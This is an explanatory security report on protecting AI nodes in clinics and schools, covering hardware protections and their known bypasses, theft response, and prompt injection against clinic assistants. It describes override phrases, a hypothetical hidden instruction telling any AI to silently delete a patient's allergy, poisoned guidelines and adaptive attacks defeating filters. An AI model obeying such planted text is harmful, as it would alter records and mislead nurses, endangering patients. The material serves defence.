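An old software version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so a signature check alone won't block it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that rollback protection stores a version number in secure memory and rejects older software. The same report notes that an attacker with the right equipment can sometimes get past Secure Boot by disturbing the chip's voltage while it checks the signature.

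Secure Boot doesn't hide what is on the disk. Its checks also usually stop at the operating system, so they would miss a tampered model file unless the operator extends them. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, in guidance that took effect on 15 July 2026, advises operators to sign models and configuration files too, and to verify them before loading.

Flaws in correctly signed software are a bigger practical problem. NVIDIA's Jetson boards are small computers that run AI in cameras, robots and industrial equipment. *Secure Boot Bypass on NVIDIA Jetson for Linux* (Kaiser, 3 September 2026) reported that someone holding a board could take control of it during start-up and obtain the key to its encrypted disk. Secure Boot didn't prevent this because the faulty script was NVIDIA's own. Kaiser works for ONEKEY, which sells product-security services, but NVIDIA reproduced the problem and released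 fixes.

ONEKEY told NVIDIA about the flaw 106 days before it was published. On publication, fixed versions existed for every major branch of the software except the one for the T4000 and T5000 boards. Operators who had patched recently were still exposed, because Kaiser found the flaw in versions 35.6.4 and 36.5. According to *CVE-2026-24154* in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), those versions fixed an earlier start-up flaw that NVIDIA disclosed in March. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-0148* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists another Jetson flaw that lets someone with physical access load untrusted code.

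A technician who can't update a board immediately can set a password on its start-up menu, which blocks the route Kaiser used. Kaiser also recommends replacing the default key with the operator's own, burned permanently into the chip. The district would then need to keep its copy of the key safe for as long as it uses the board.

Updates can't repair a flaw in the chip itself. *Mjolnir* (2026) examines the root of trust, the component that starts the chain of checks, and notes that errors in its permanent program or circuits stay in every device sold. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust, also has core firmware that can be updated. Of 34 known security-relevant bugs in that firmware, 15 concerned permissions, authentication, signature checks or data that changed between being checked and being used.

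Some cheap hardware can't check whether the first program it loads is genuine. *Opportunities and Challenges in Securely Reusing and Repurposing Mobile Devices* (2026) describes the Allwinner A64, the chip in the PinePhone, whose permanent program can't verify signatures. Later programs can be configured to do so, but an intruder can replace the program that does the checking. A district should therefore ask about Secure Boot before it buys 200 devices.

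### Disk encryption

Disk encryption makes everything on the disk unreadable without a key. Encryption doesn't protect the data if the key is in a file next to it, so many computers keep the key in a separate security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The chip can be set to release the key only if the start-up programs match the expected ones. A thief who moves the disk to another computer can't read the data because the key is still in the first computer's chip.

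The protection ends once the device has started, because the operating system then decrypts files for any program with permission to read them. It therefore does not protect the data on a stolen tablet that is already unlocked.

The chip must also send the key to the processor. Some industrial computers made by Moxa sent it unencrypted, so someone who opened the case and attached equipment could record it. Moxa later encrypted that connection, but in June 2026 NVD's *CVE-2026-9266* reported that a mistake in the settings made the encryption useless. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0714* (2026), the original attack requires extended possession of the device. A burglar who takes the server home has enough time, though few burglars have the skill.

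A stolen server that unlocks its own disk will still start normally and stop at the login screen. The thief can then look for a flaw like the one in the Jetson boards. Requiring a PIN at start-up is safer, because the chip won't release the disk key without it. But after each power cut, the clinic would have no assistant until someone typed the PIN, and staff would probably write it on the case.

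### Protected execution

Protected execution runs a program in the same kind of protected processor area that can hide clinics' updates from a coordinator's administrator. It stops an intruder who has taken over the operating system from directly copying the keys or weights the program uses. It doesn't fix flaws in the program, and an approved program may still pass a secret to the wrong recipient. On the Jetson boards, the protected program that held the disk key gave it to start-up software that an attacker could control.

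The protection on current servers is weak against someone who has physical possession of the machine. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) placed a device between a server's memory and processor to record the traffic. The processor encrypts this traffic, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. An observer who learns which encrypted text represents a value can recognise that value whenever it reappears at that address. The researchers recovered secret keys by matching these repetitions.

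The equipment cost less than $1,000 second-hand, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The researchers extracted the keys used to certify an Intel server's state from fully updated machines. They could then forge evidence that a program was running under protection, and they passed NVIDIA's equivalent check for AI chips while running programs with no protection. Intel indicated that it can't fix the encryption on existing processors through an update. Intel and AMD regard physical attacks as outside the scope of these protections.

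In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix. An older design for personal computers resisted this type of attack by changing the encryption at every write, but Intel discontinued it partly because it was slow.

Attackers don't always need to open a device to extract its secrets. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret used to derive the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors.

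Few clinics or schools have such processors, and a thief who wants to sell a computer won't attach recording equipment to its memory. The findings matter more to a supplier that installs a private model on a clinic's server and relies on protected execution to hide the model from the people who maintain the server. The district should also be wary if a hosting company says that protected execution makes it unnecessary to ask who can enter its building.

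### Attestation

For attestation, a node calculates a checksum of each program during boot and stores the results in its security chip. The district's server sends the node a random number. The chip signs the checksums together with this number, so the node can't reuse an old answer, and the server compares the checksums with its list of approved versions.

Attestation detects nodes that missed an update or whose start-up software someone has replaced. It doesn't detect flaws in an approved program, because "attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct", as *AMD SEV-SNP* puts it. It also can't reveal theft, because a stolen server has the same chip and software and still passes the check after the thief has moved it.

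Sakurai addresses a related problem, in which an attacker passes off their own machine as one that belongs to a trusted organisation. The organisation issues a certificate for the unique number in each of its processors, and the checking server accepts only machines with such a certificate. The extra check takes about 5 milliseconds. The organisation can revoke a certificate without waiting for the processor's manufacturer.

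The design assumes that attackers can't physically reach the organisation's own machines, which a district with 200 nodes in ordinary buildings can't guarantee. It still helps after a theft, because the district can shut out the missing machine by revoking one certificate, once somebody has noticed the theft and reported it.

### Releasing secrets only on evidence

Attestation has little effect if the node already holds every password it needs. With evidence-gated release, a node receives its credentials and models only after it has shown what it is running. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (September 2026) describes this approach for machines that customers own and run themselves.

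The server checks the node's software through attestation and the model files through their provenance. Microsoft requires both because either the model or the system running it could be compromised while the other passes its check. The server then releases the secrets on a renewable lease. When the lease expires, the node must supply fresh evidence, and the server withholds the secrets if the node's state no longer matches the approved one.

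This limits the theft of secrets from storage, because a switched-off node need not hold them in usable form. It is weaker against theft from a running machine, which must decrypt the secrets to use them. Microsoft also concedes that physical controls must "address what measurement cannot see". For a clinic, that means a locked steel cabinet bolted to the wall, with enough ventilation for the computer inside. Microsoft sells products for this kind of security, and its article gives no measurements of cost or results.

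### A node that is offline for a month

In the hypothetical district, 30 of the 200 nodes connect only once a month. Suppose each of these nodes renews its lease whenever it connects, and its assistant stops working when the lease expires.

| Length of lease | Days without service in 30 | Delay it can absorb | Longest use after a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 23 | None | 7 days |
| 30 days | 0 | None | 30 days |
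| 45 days | 0 | 15 days | 45 days |
| 90 days | 0 | 60 days | 90 days |

A 7-day lease would leave the clinic without its assistant for more than three-quarters of the month. A 45-day lease would keep the service running if a connection is late, but it would also let a thief use a stolen node for weeks. Microsoft warns that disconnected sites can't rely on live revocation, so the district can't shorten a lease it has already granted to an offline node.

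The 120 nodes that connect daily can use a three-day lease, and the 50 that connect weekly can use a two-week lease. Only 15 percent of the fleet would then need the long lease, though these nodes are probably the least protected from theft.

The conflict is smaller if the district grants each secret separately. The clinic's login for the district's record system works only with a connection, and the record system can then refuse a stolen node at once. This login can therefore expire after an hour, with the node collecting a new one whenever it comes online. Treatment guidelines and an open-weight model contain nothing secret, so they need no lease. The patient records stored on the node are then the main reason for a long lease. The clinic could limit these to patients it expects to see before the next connection.

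An expired lease also doesn't have to stop every function. Azure Local is Microsoft's software for running cloud services on a customer's own machines. According to the *Azure Local FAQ*, connected installations must contact Microsoft at least once every 30 days. If they miss the deadline, existing programs keep running but administrators can't create new virtual machines. Similarly, a clinic could lose access to stored records but keep the guideline assistant, and the nurse could use paper records in the meantime.

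Security settings can also lapse. Microsoft states that when a machine managed through Azure Arc, its service for machines outside its own data centres, is disconnected for 14 days, the software deletes certain centrally assigned policies. After 45 to 90 days, the machine's identity expires and it can no longer connect to the service. A node that connects monthly would lack those policies about half the time. The technicians should check for such limits before they choose a management service.

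A lease on an offline node also depends on the node's own clock. A thief may be able to set the clock back, and a cheap computer with a dead clock battery may start up with a date years in the past. The release program should therefore use protected storage to record the latest date it has read, and reject any earlier date. It also needs an emergency code, so that a faulty clock doesn't lock a clinic out of its records.

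### The theft of a clinic server

Suppose a burglar steals a clinic's server on Friday night and staff discover the theft on Monday morning, about 60 hours later. Technicians had already secured the server with the measures described earlier, personal logins and an account limited to the clinic's patients.

| What the server holds | Disk not encrypted | Disk encrypted, keys held in hardware |
|---|---|---|
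| Patient records and saved questions | Readable on any computer | Unreadable unless the thief gets past the login or start-up checks |
| Account for the record system | Usable from anywhere until the district closes it | Usable only through the stolen server |
| Tunnel key | Opens the district's network from anywhere | Usable only through the stolen server |
| Open-weight model | Already public | Already public |
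| The computer | Lost | Lost |

If a stolen computer's disk is unencrypted, the thief or a buyer can spend the whole weekend looking up patients. If the disk is encrypted with keys held in hardware, the computer still starts, unlocks its disk and may connect to the district's tunnel, but it requires a login. The district must cancel the same access in both cases, because it can't know how skilled the thief is.

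A technician should revoke the tunnel key first, because it gives access to other machines, then disable the account for the record system and revoke the key for the cloud model. The technician should revoke the server's certificate next, or the thief could renew the lease or use the certificate to set up a false server that nurses' tablets would trust. If the clinic takes part in federated learning, the coordinator must also stop accepting its updates. Finally, nurses should change their passwords, including on other systems where they used the same one.

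With separate credentials for each node, a technician could do most of this from the office in a morning. If all 200 nodes shared one password, technicians would have to replace it on every node, and the old one would keep working for up to a month on the 30 nodes that connect monthly.

A school server that runs only a tutor may contain pupils' conversations and the district's Wi-Fi password. A farm adviser's tablet that diagnoses leaf diseases on the device may hold nothing more sensitive than photographs and a few farmers' phone numbers.

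### Remote wiping and disposal

The Canadian Centre recommends that operators be able to erase lost devices remotely and cancel their access. An erase command reaches only a device that connects to a network, so it works better for a resold phone than for a disk removed from a server. Technicians can cancel access without reaching the stolen device, so they should do that first.

Remote wiping also lets an attacker erase every device in a fleet. On 11 March 2026, attackers disrupted the Microsoft systems of Stryker, a medical technology company. According to Healthcare Dive, security researchers believe that the attackers gained administrator access to Intune, the company's device-management program, and used it to wipe devices. The attackers claimed to have reached 200,000 devices, which Stryker had not confirmed.

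After the cyberattack on Stryker, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued advice, which AABB's *CISA Urges Stronger Endpoint Security Controls Following Cyberattack on Stryker* (2026) summarises. Administrators should have only the access they need and use logins that resist phishing, and a second administrator should approve any high-impact action. The district's three technicians could get that approval by phoning a colleague to confirm each wipe. The program should also refuse to wipe more than a few devices a day.

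Retired devices can expose as much data as stolen ones. If each node lasts five years, the district retires 40 a year, some of which will go to repair shops, schools or market stalls. NIST, the US standards institute, revised its *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* in September 2025 to focus on organisation-wide programmes for erasing devices instead of individual wipes.

If a disk is encrypted, a technician can erase it by destroying the key. This takes seconds, whereas overwriting a terabyte at 100 megabytes per second takes nearly three hours. Destroying the key works only if the disk was encrypted before anyone stored patient data on it and no copy of the key remains, such as a recovery key in an office drawer or on a management server. NIST (2025) includes guidance on when organisations may use this method with externally managed keys.

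A node that no longer starts can't carry out the command to erase its data, so a technician should remove its disk and destroy it. On many tablets the storage is soldered to the main board, so the board must be destroyed too. The technician should also cancel the retired device's accounts and certificate and record its serial number. Without that record, nobody can tell whether a tablet found in a market a year later still held patient data when it left the district.

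## Hidden instructions in messages, documents and images

An attacker can target a clinic's AI assistant without stealing its server or reaching its network if staff give the assistant the attacker's text. Clinics receive letters, laboratory reports and photographs from outside every day, and an assistant that summarises them processes everything they contain, including any hidden instructions.

### Why the model can't keep instructions apart

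A chat template puts markers between the operator's instructions, the nurse's question and the documents, but the markers are part of the same text, and the model calculates each next word from all of it. A database program, by contrast, can receive a command and the values a user typed through separate channels, so that it never runs a value as a command.

Developers train models to follow instructions and to give the operator's instructions more weight, but some wordings overcome this tendency, especially those that imitate an official source. *LongPIBench* (2026) reports that when an 8-billion-weight Llama model summarised emails, plain hidden instructions succeeded in 21 percent of cases and ones that claimed authority succeeded in 70 percent.

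*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes this as a mismatch of authority. A hospital doctor may decide what a referral letter contains but has no right to direct the clinic's AI assistant. A nurse makes this distinction automatically, but the model has only the text and cannot reliably tell what authority each sentence carries.

### Commands from users, commands in documents and false facts

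In direct prompt injection, the user types the instruction. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives the example of someone who tells an assistant to ignore its previous instructions and list all patients diagnosed with HIV. The request can succeed only if the assistant's account can open those records. Pupils use the same method when they persuade a school's AI tutor to ignore its rules.

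In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instruction in a document, web page or image, and a user unknowingly triggers it by asking an AI assistant for a summary. If the user is a nurse, the assistant then acts with her permissions, so her personal login doesn't prevent the attack.

A false reference document might state that the maximum dose of a medicine is twice the real one, and an assistant that retrieves it may repeat the error. A filter that searches for commands won't catch the document because it contains none. Unlike poisoned training data, the document doesn't change the model's weights, so a technician can delete it in a minute once somebody notices it.

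Models readily repeat false medical claims. Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) describes tests at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, in which chatbots elaborated on invented medical details in up to 83 percent of simulated cases. A forged guideline would naturally be written in a physician's voice, and a later study that put more than 3.4 million prompts to 20 models found them far more likely to accept misinformation in that voice, according to Science-Based Medicine.

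### The JAMA Network Open study

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*, December 2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues tested prompt injection in simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They wrote 12 scenarios, and five clinicians agreed on how much harm the attacker's chosen advice would do in each.

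Each conversation had six turns. At the third, when the patient asked for treatment, a program added the attacker's instructions to the patient's message. To elicit advice such as red ginseng for diabetes, the instructions used details of the patient's case. To elicit the most dangerous advice, such as thalidomide (a drug that causes severe birth defects) during pregnancy, they included invented research summaries or guideline excerpts. The researchers ran each scenario three times per model with the attack and three times without it, for a total of 216 conversations.

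The models gave the unsafe advice in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4 percent) and in four of the 108 conversations without an attack. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini gave it in every attacked conversation, and Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36. In 69.4 percent of the attacked conversations, the advice persisted two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety.

For extremely harmful advice, Lee and colleagues report that the attack succeeded in 33 of 36 conversations (91.7 percent). However, their list contains five such scenarios, which would make 45 conversations. They may have swapped this result with the one for high-harm advice, 42 of 45 (93.3 percent), but both rates are above 90 percent.

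In a smaller experiment, the researchers simulated malicious browser code that altered the patient's first message to try to make larger models recommend thalidomide. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended it in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did in four of five.

This is indirect evidence for a clinic that runs its own model. The conversations were simulated, no clinician took part, and all six models were commercial. The attacker could also rewrite the user's message. Someone who controlled a nurse's browser, or who had reached a server without a login, could do that, but the author of a letter could not.

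### Hidden text in medical images

Models that accept images also read writing in them, so a picture can carry an instruction. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues reported this for cancer images in a 2024 preprint, followed in February 2025 by their journal article, *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*. They used 18 images of confirmed tumours, including scans, skin photographs and tissue slides, and tried to make four models ignore the tumour. They put the instruction in the accompanying text, in the image or in the image before it. Some of the writing in the images was tiny or so faint that a doctor would probably miss it.

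| Model | Tumours missed without the instruction | Tumours missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Instructions in faint writing worked about as well as those in obvious writing on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but less well on the two Claude models. The models also missed many tumours without any attack, so no clinic should have relied on them for diagnosis.

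Researchers have since tried the attack in other fields. *AI in Dermato-Oncology* tested whether one misleading word in a skin image or its metadata could change a diagnosis, and *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) studied the attack in surgery. *Coupled or Independent?* (Paul, Shovo and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant follow-up for local sites because it used two open-weight models with 7 billion weights each, small enough to run on a clinic's server.

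The models had to decide whether each of 344 skin photographs showed cancer. The researchers added faint text to each photograph that contradicted the true diagnosis. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on cancers and the accuracy on harmless or precancerous lesions, fell from 74.1 percent to 38.4 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Paul and colleagues then added a tool that finds similar photographs with known diagnoses. Balanced accuracy under attack fell further, to 24.7 percent, when the tool first cropped the photograph to the lesion. Cropping kept the hidden text large enough for the tool to pick up, and the tool and the model were both wrong in 55 percent of cases. When the tool used the whole photograph, shrinking the image made the text too small to pick up, and both were wrong in 35 percent of cases. Comparing their answers can't reveal a shared error,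 because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always agree.

A program that detects writing in photographs caught 83 percent of the altered ones and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the clean ones. At a clinic that takes 100 skin photographs a month, a nurse would have to recheck about five harmless ones, which is little work. The program would miss manipulations that don't use text.

### Small open-weight models

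Tests from 2026 give very different attack success rates for the models that local sites can run, largely because the tasks differ. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested five models on turning industrial documents, such as safety data sheets and inspection notes, into structured records. An assistant that fills in a patient record from a letter does much the same job. In 3,000 trials, attacks succeeded 83.8 to 89.7 percent of the time on three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The rate was 55.8 percent on GPT-4o and 10.7 percent on a Claude Sonnet model, whose version the paper gives inconsistently.

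These averages combine instructions at the end of the prompt, which succeeded 73.2 percent of the time across all five models, with instructions inside the document, which succeeded 57.0 percent of the time. The second figure is closer to a clinic's situation. Instructions to replace a true fact with a false one worked best, succeeding in every trial on GPT-4o and in 45 percent of trials on Claude. Watson and colleagues suggest this is because a request to correct a detail looks like ordinary work. They used language models to generate the test documents from templates, edited the documents by hand, and counted successes by searching the output for expected words.

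Attacks succeed less often when models carry out longer tasks with tools. In *INFUSE* (2026), a 3-billion-weight Llama model followed the attacker in 29.9 percent of cases, the 8-billion version in 22.0 percent and a 27-billion-weight Gemma model in 13.8 percent. But the smallest model completed only 17.5 percent of its ordinary tasks without an attack. In *LongPIBench*, when the same small Llama model screened job applications, every kind of hidden instruction succeeded at least 93 percent of the time. Without an attack, the model gave the attacker's preferred answer in 5 percent of cases.

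A district should therefore test its own model on the kinds of letters it handles. It could start with *MPIB* (2026), a collection of 9,697 medical test cases on subjects such as dosing and triage. Some of these cases deliver the attack through retrieved documents.

Larger models resist hidden instructions better but are still vulnerable. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attack attempts on 13 models and succeeded against all of them, at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 percent. The participants could see the whole conversation, which a real attacker usually can't. Model family and training method affected the success rate more than general ability did.

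Even a 0.5 percent success rate is a lot if attackers can easily make many attempts. If each of 200 letters carries a hidden instruction with an independent 0.5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Success also depends on how the instruction arrives. In *LivePI* (2026), instructions in emails succeeded 2 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the model, while instructions in group chats succeeded on every model.

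### Poisoned reference documents

According to *ToxicRAG* (2026), a false document in the guideline folder does harm only if the search program retrieves it for the question and the model adopts its claim. Search programs rank passages by their similarity to the question, so an attacker will write about one narrow subject in the words nurses are likely to use. In *ToxicRAG*, the attacker is limited to one document per question.

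Careful reading is a weak defence against false documents. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), two doctoral candidates in medicine looked for altered texts in a pool of 200. On a scale where 1 means finding every altered text with no false alarms, they averaged 0.49 when 20 texts were altered and 0.09 when two were, though two readers are a tiny sample. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), ten reviewers flagged 14.7 percent of fluent false documents, compared with 56.7 percent of those made by an older, clumsier method. These reviewers were language-technology researchers, and a pharmacist might spot a wrong dose more easily.

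Automatic detection produces false alarms and adds delay. The detector in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) caught 88 percent of poisoned material when the search returned five documents, with a false-alarm rate of 13 percent. With ten documents it caught 99 percent, but the false-alarm rate rose to 58 percent and the time per question rose from about four seconds to ten. Detection might take longer on a clinic's computer.

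Controlling who can add documents is much easier. A clinic assistant needs perhaps a few hundred guidelines, nearly all from the ministry, so one pharmacist and one technician at the district office could approve each addition, sign the collection and send it to every node. Patient letters and pages copied from the web should never go into the collection. A patient's letter stored there could appear in an answer about someone else.

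### Defences and attackers who adapt

An operator can, at no cost, add a warning to the prompt that documents may contain false or hostile text. Mount Sinai researchers found that one such sentence reduced chatbots' errors over invented medical details, Becker's Hospital Review reports in *AI chatbots spread medical misinformation, Mount Sinai finds*. Prompt changes have worked less well against hidden instructions. Clusmann and colleagues told their models to answer ethically, which cut the attack's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8 to 27.8 percent but made no significant difference on the other three models. Asking a second copy of the model to check the first didn't work reliably either.

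Most defences look stronger than they are because their developers test them on a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues designed new attacks for each of 12 published defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

| Defence | What it does | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
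| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to concentrate on it | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the document | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 2% | 96% |

Markers that separate trusted from untrusted text fail because the model still processes both, and an attacker can present the malicious task as a step that the user's request requires. Training a model to resist hidden instructions fails when the attacker finds wording unlike the training examples.

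Filters are small models that label a text as safe or unsafe before it reaches the main model. Nasr and colleagues tested four filters, and adapted attacks got past three of them more than 90 percent of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71 percent of the time. Many of the successful texts read like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also block legitimate ones. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) similarly found that light defences for ten open models with 1 to 7 billion weights stopped simple attacks but consistently let through long prompts with elaborate reasoning.

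Another defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the model tries to take the same actions in both runs. Adapted attacks got past it 76 percent of the time, and 95 percent when the attacker knew how it worked. MELON also roughly doubles the computing needed for each request, which would cause a noticeable delay in a clinic with one slow machine.

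Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets and, in many cases, feedback from the defence. A criminal who sends the same letter to a thousand clinics has neither, and Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters against such unsophisticated attacks. The district should use a warning, markers and a light filter, but it shouldn't rely on them when deciding what the assistant is permitted to do.

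### The mediator

Ordinary software can enforce limits that the model can't. A mediator between the model and its tools checks each call and carries out only actions on an approved list. It must check every call because any tool result may contain a hidden instruction, and each result goes back to the model as more text, as *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) describes.

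The list should follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires.

| What the model requests | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Search the treatment guidelines | Runs the search |
| Read a patient's record | Opens only the record that the nurse has on her screen |
| Change a patient's record | Holds the change until the nurse approves it |
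| Send a message | Accepts only addresses on the district's list, after approval |
| Delete a record or run a command | Refuses |

When the model requests a patient's record, the mediator should take the patient number from the nurse's session and ignore any number the model supplies. Otherwise, a hidden instruction could make the model request a neighbour's record.

A letter cannot add an action to the list, however persuasive its wording. Nasr and colleagues did not include a mediator among their 12 defences, so there is no comparable success rate. The mediator's protection fails if its software has a flaw, if a technician adds a broad permission to save time, or if the model can reach the record system by another route.

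### A referral letter with a hidden line

In a hypothetical case, a woman with a recorded penicillin allergy brings a referral letter from a private practice to one of the district's clinics. A criminal has taken over the practice's computer and adds an instruction to every letter, in white text on a white background, for any AI system to delete recorded allergies without mentioning the deletion. The letter looks normal on screen and on paper.

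The nurse uploads the file and asks the assistant to summarise the letter and update the record. The program that extracts the text ignores its colour, so the hidden line reaches the model with the rest.

If the assistant can write to the record directly, the model may issue a command to empty the allergy field, which the software carries out. The summary covers the referral and the blood pressure but leaves out the allergy. Months later, another nurse opens the record, finds no allergy and gives the woman amoxicillin, a type of penicillin.

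With a mediator, the nurse sees the same request on screen as a proposed change to the allergy, from "penicillin" to "none", and can accept or reject it. The mediator takes the old value from the record system, and the model can't alter the display. The nurse finds nothing about allergies in the letter, asks the patient and rejects the change. The mediator logs the request, so the technicians can look for other letters from the same practice.

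This depends on the nurse reading the question. If she approves 40 correct changes a day at 20 seconds each, that takes 13 minutes, and she will probably start approving them without looking. The district can reserve approval for a few kinds of change and have staff edit allergies by hand.

The clinic can also turn each page into a picture and extract the text from that, which removes white text on a white background. Faint or tiny text may remain, and the extraction will introduce mistakes, particularly with handwriting.

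### What the mediator lets through

A mediator controls actions, and a wrong answer requires no action.

| What the hidden text aims for | Assistant that writes to the record | Mediator and nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the allergy | The record changes unnoticed | The nurse can reject the change |
| Add other patients' details to the summary | Succeeds if the account can open their records | The mediator supplies only this patient's record |
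| Send the record to an outside address | Succeeds if the assistant can send messages | The mediator refuses |
| State in the summary that there is no allergy | The nurse gets a false summary | The nurse gets a false summary |
| Recommend double the usual dose | The nurse gets wrong advice | The nurse gets wrong advice |

Other software can catch some of these errors. The record system can display recorded allergies beside the assistant's summary, and a program that compares doses with the national medicines list can warn about a double dose. For advice without a number, such as a recommendation to send a sick child home, the assistant can show the guideline passage behind its answer so that the nurse can compare the two. This helps when the hidden instruction was in a letter. If the guideline itself is false, the passage will match the advice and give the nurse more reason to trust it.

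## AI in clinics and hospitals

A hidden instruction in a referral letter can make an AI assistant delete an allergy from a patient's record only if the assistant is connected to the record system. Most clinical nodes have several connections, and an intruder who takes over a node can use all of them.

### What a clinical node connects to

| Connection | What an intruder could read | What they could change | What they could block | Most serious harm |
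|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | Diagnoses, medicines, addresses | Allergies, doses, notes | Access to a patient's history | Wrong treatment |
| Imaging archive | Scans with names and birth dates | Scans and the names attached to them | New scans on their way to a doctor | Missed diagnosis |
| Laboratory system | Test results, including HIV tests | A value, or the patient it belongs to | Urgent results | Wrong treatment |
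| Bedside devices | Pulse, oxygen level, drip rate | Pump settings and alarm limits | Alarms | Immediate injury |
| Staff phones | Messages and saved logins | Messages to colleagues | Calls to the doctor on duty | Delay |

The table assumes that the node's account can do everything the connected system allows. An intruder can use a read-only account only to disclose data, but could also cause wrong treatment through an account that can write. Even without any permissions, an intruder can cause delay by switching off a node that staff rely on.

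Imaging archives often give a node far more access than it needs. Scanners, archives and viewing programs exchange images through a standard called DICOM, and each file combines the picture with details such as the patient's name, date of birth and doctor. Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, explain that the standard makes logins optional and doesn't require an archive to distinguish a harmless connection test from a command to download files. An AI program that only needs to receive chest X-rays may therefore be able to search the whole archive, copy it to another address and store altered images in it. An intruder could also change the program's output without altering the images. If the program sorts scans by urgency, this could move a stroke patient to the bottom of the radiologist's list.

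Changing a single laboratory result could harm a patient. A haemoglobin level of 5 grams per decilitre in a small child is an emergency, while 11 is normal. If results reach the patient's record only through the AI node, an intruder could replace one value with the other, and the nurse would see a plausible number. The laboratory system should therefore send results directly to the record, and the node should have read-only access to them.

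A program that warns of a patient's decline needs to read the bedside monitor but does not need to control the infusion pump. In The National's *How are hospitals preparing for increased cyber attacks and power cuts?* (2026), Shamsheer Vayalil, head of the hospital group Burjeel Holdings, mentions recent attacks on infusion pumps and blood stores, though he names no hospital. The same article describes hackers who raised refrigerator temperatures in more than 700 French supermarkets in October. A vaccine fridge that staff can adjust over the network is open to the same kind of attack.

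Davy Preuveneers, innovation manager at the Belgian university KU Leuven, studied phones as assistants for people with diabetes in 2008. In the December 2026 Help Net Security interview *If you can’t patch a medical device, change everything around it*, he said he would no longer treat the phone as a trusted device. He thinks the main threat is now the phone's dozens of other apps rather than a thief, so a clinic phone with only a few approved apps is safer than a nurse's own.

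### Why hospitals can't copy banks

Preuveneers points out that banks deliberately slow customers down with extra login steps, transaction limits and waiting periods for raising those limits. Hospitals relax some controls because a delay may harm a patient, so a ward computer may stay logged in for a whole shift.

An AI assistant on a shared clinic computer works under the account of whoever logged in that morning. If a nurse logged in and a visitor types a request at noon, the log records it under the nurse's name. The log also can't show whether the nurse or the model wrote a note unless the software labels each entry, as Preuveneers recommends. Staff could instead tap a badge on a reader, which takes a couple of seconds and identifies each user, but the clinic must buy the readers and replace lost badges.

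Hospitals also have "break-glass" access, which lets a clinician open any record in an emergency and is reviewed afterwards. This works for people because they open records slowly and have to explain themselves to colleagues. A program that opens one record a second could copy 28,800 in an eight-hour shift, before anyone reads the log. The AI node's account should therefore have no emergency access. The nurse can open the record herself, and the mediator can then give the assistant that one record.

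In a small clinic, the person who used the emergency access may be the only one on duty, so the district office should review each use. At three minutes per case, reviewing 20 cases a month would take an hour.

Preuveneers argues that banks could learn from hospitals too, because hospitals have found that people work around inconvenient controls. If a clinic makes its nurses type a long password 30 times a day, they will soon write it on a sticky note.

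Medical equipment also lasts much longer than a bank's computers. Sher Baig, who runs the security company Cyber Salus, told a conference in June that such devices stay in use for 15 to 20 years on old operating systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*. If an operating system receives security updates for ten years, a scanner used for 18 years goes without them for eight. Even when a fix exists, medical device law may require the manufacturer to get a new certification before installing it.

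### Controls around devices that nobody can patch

Preuveneers suggests protecting outdated devices by securing everything around them, an approach borrowed from factories and power plants, which have had this problem for years. Suppose a clinic has an old ultrasound machine whose manufacturer no longer issues updates. A technician puts it in its own network zone, where it can contact only the imaging archive. The manufacturer's engineers can connect from outside only when the clinic has asked for help, for a limited time, and the clinic records the session. The technician also blocks the USB ports and restricts the screen to the scanning program. The AI node collects images from the archive and never contacts the machine directly.

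These controls make some tasks less convenient. The engineer can't repair a fault at night unless someone opens the connection. Staff can no longer copy an image to a memory stick for a patient to take to the hospital, so the clinic needs a printer or an approved way to send files.

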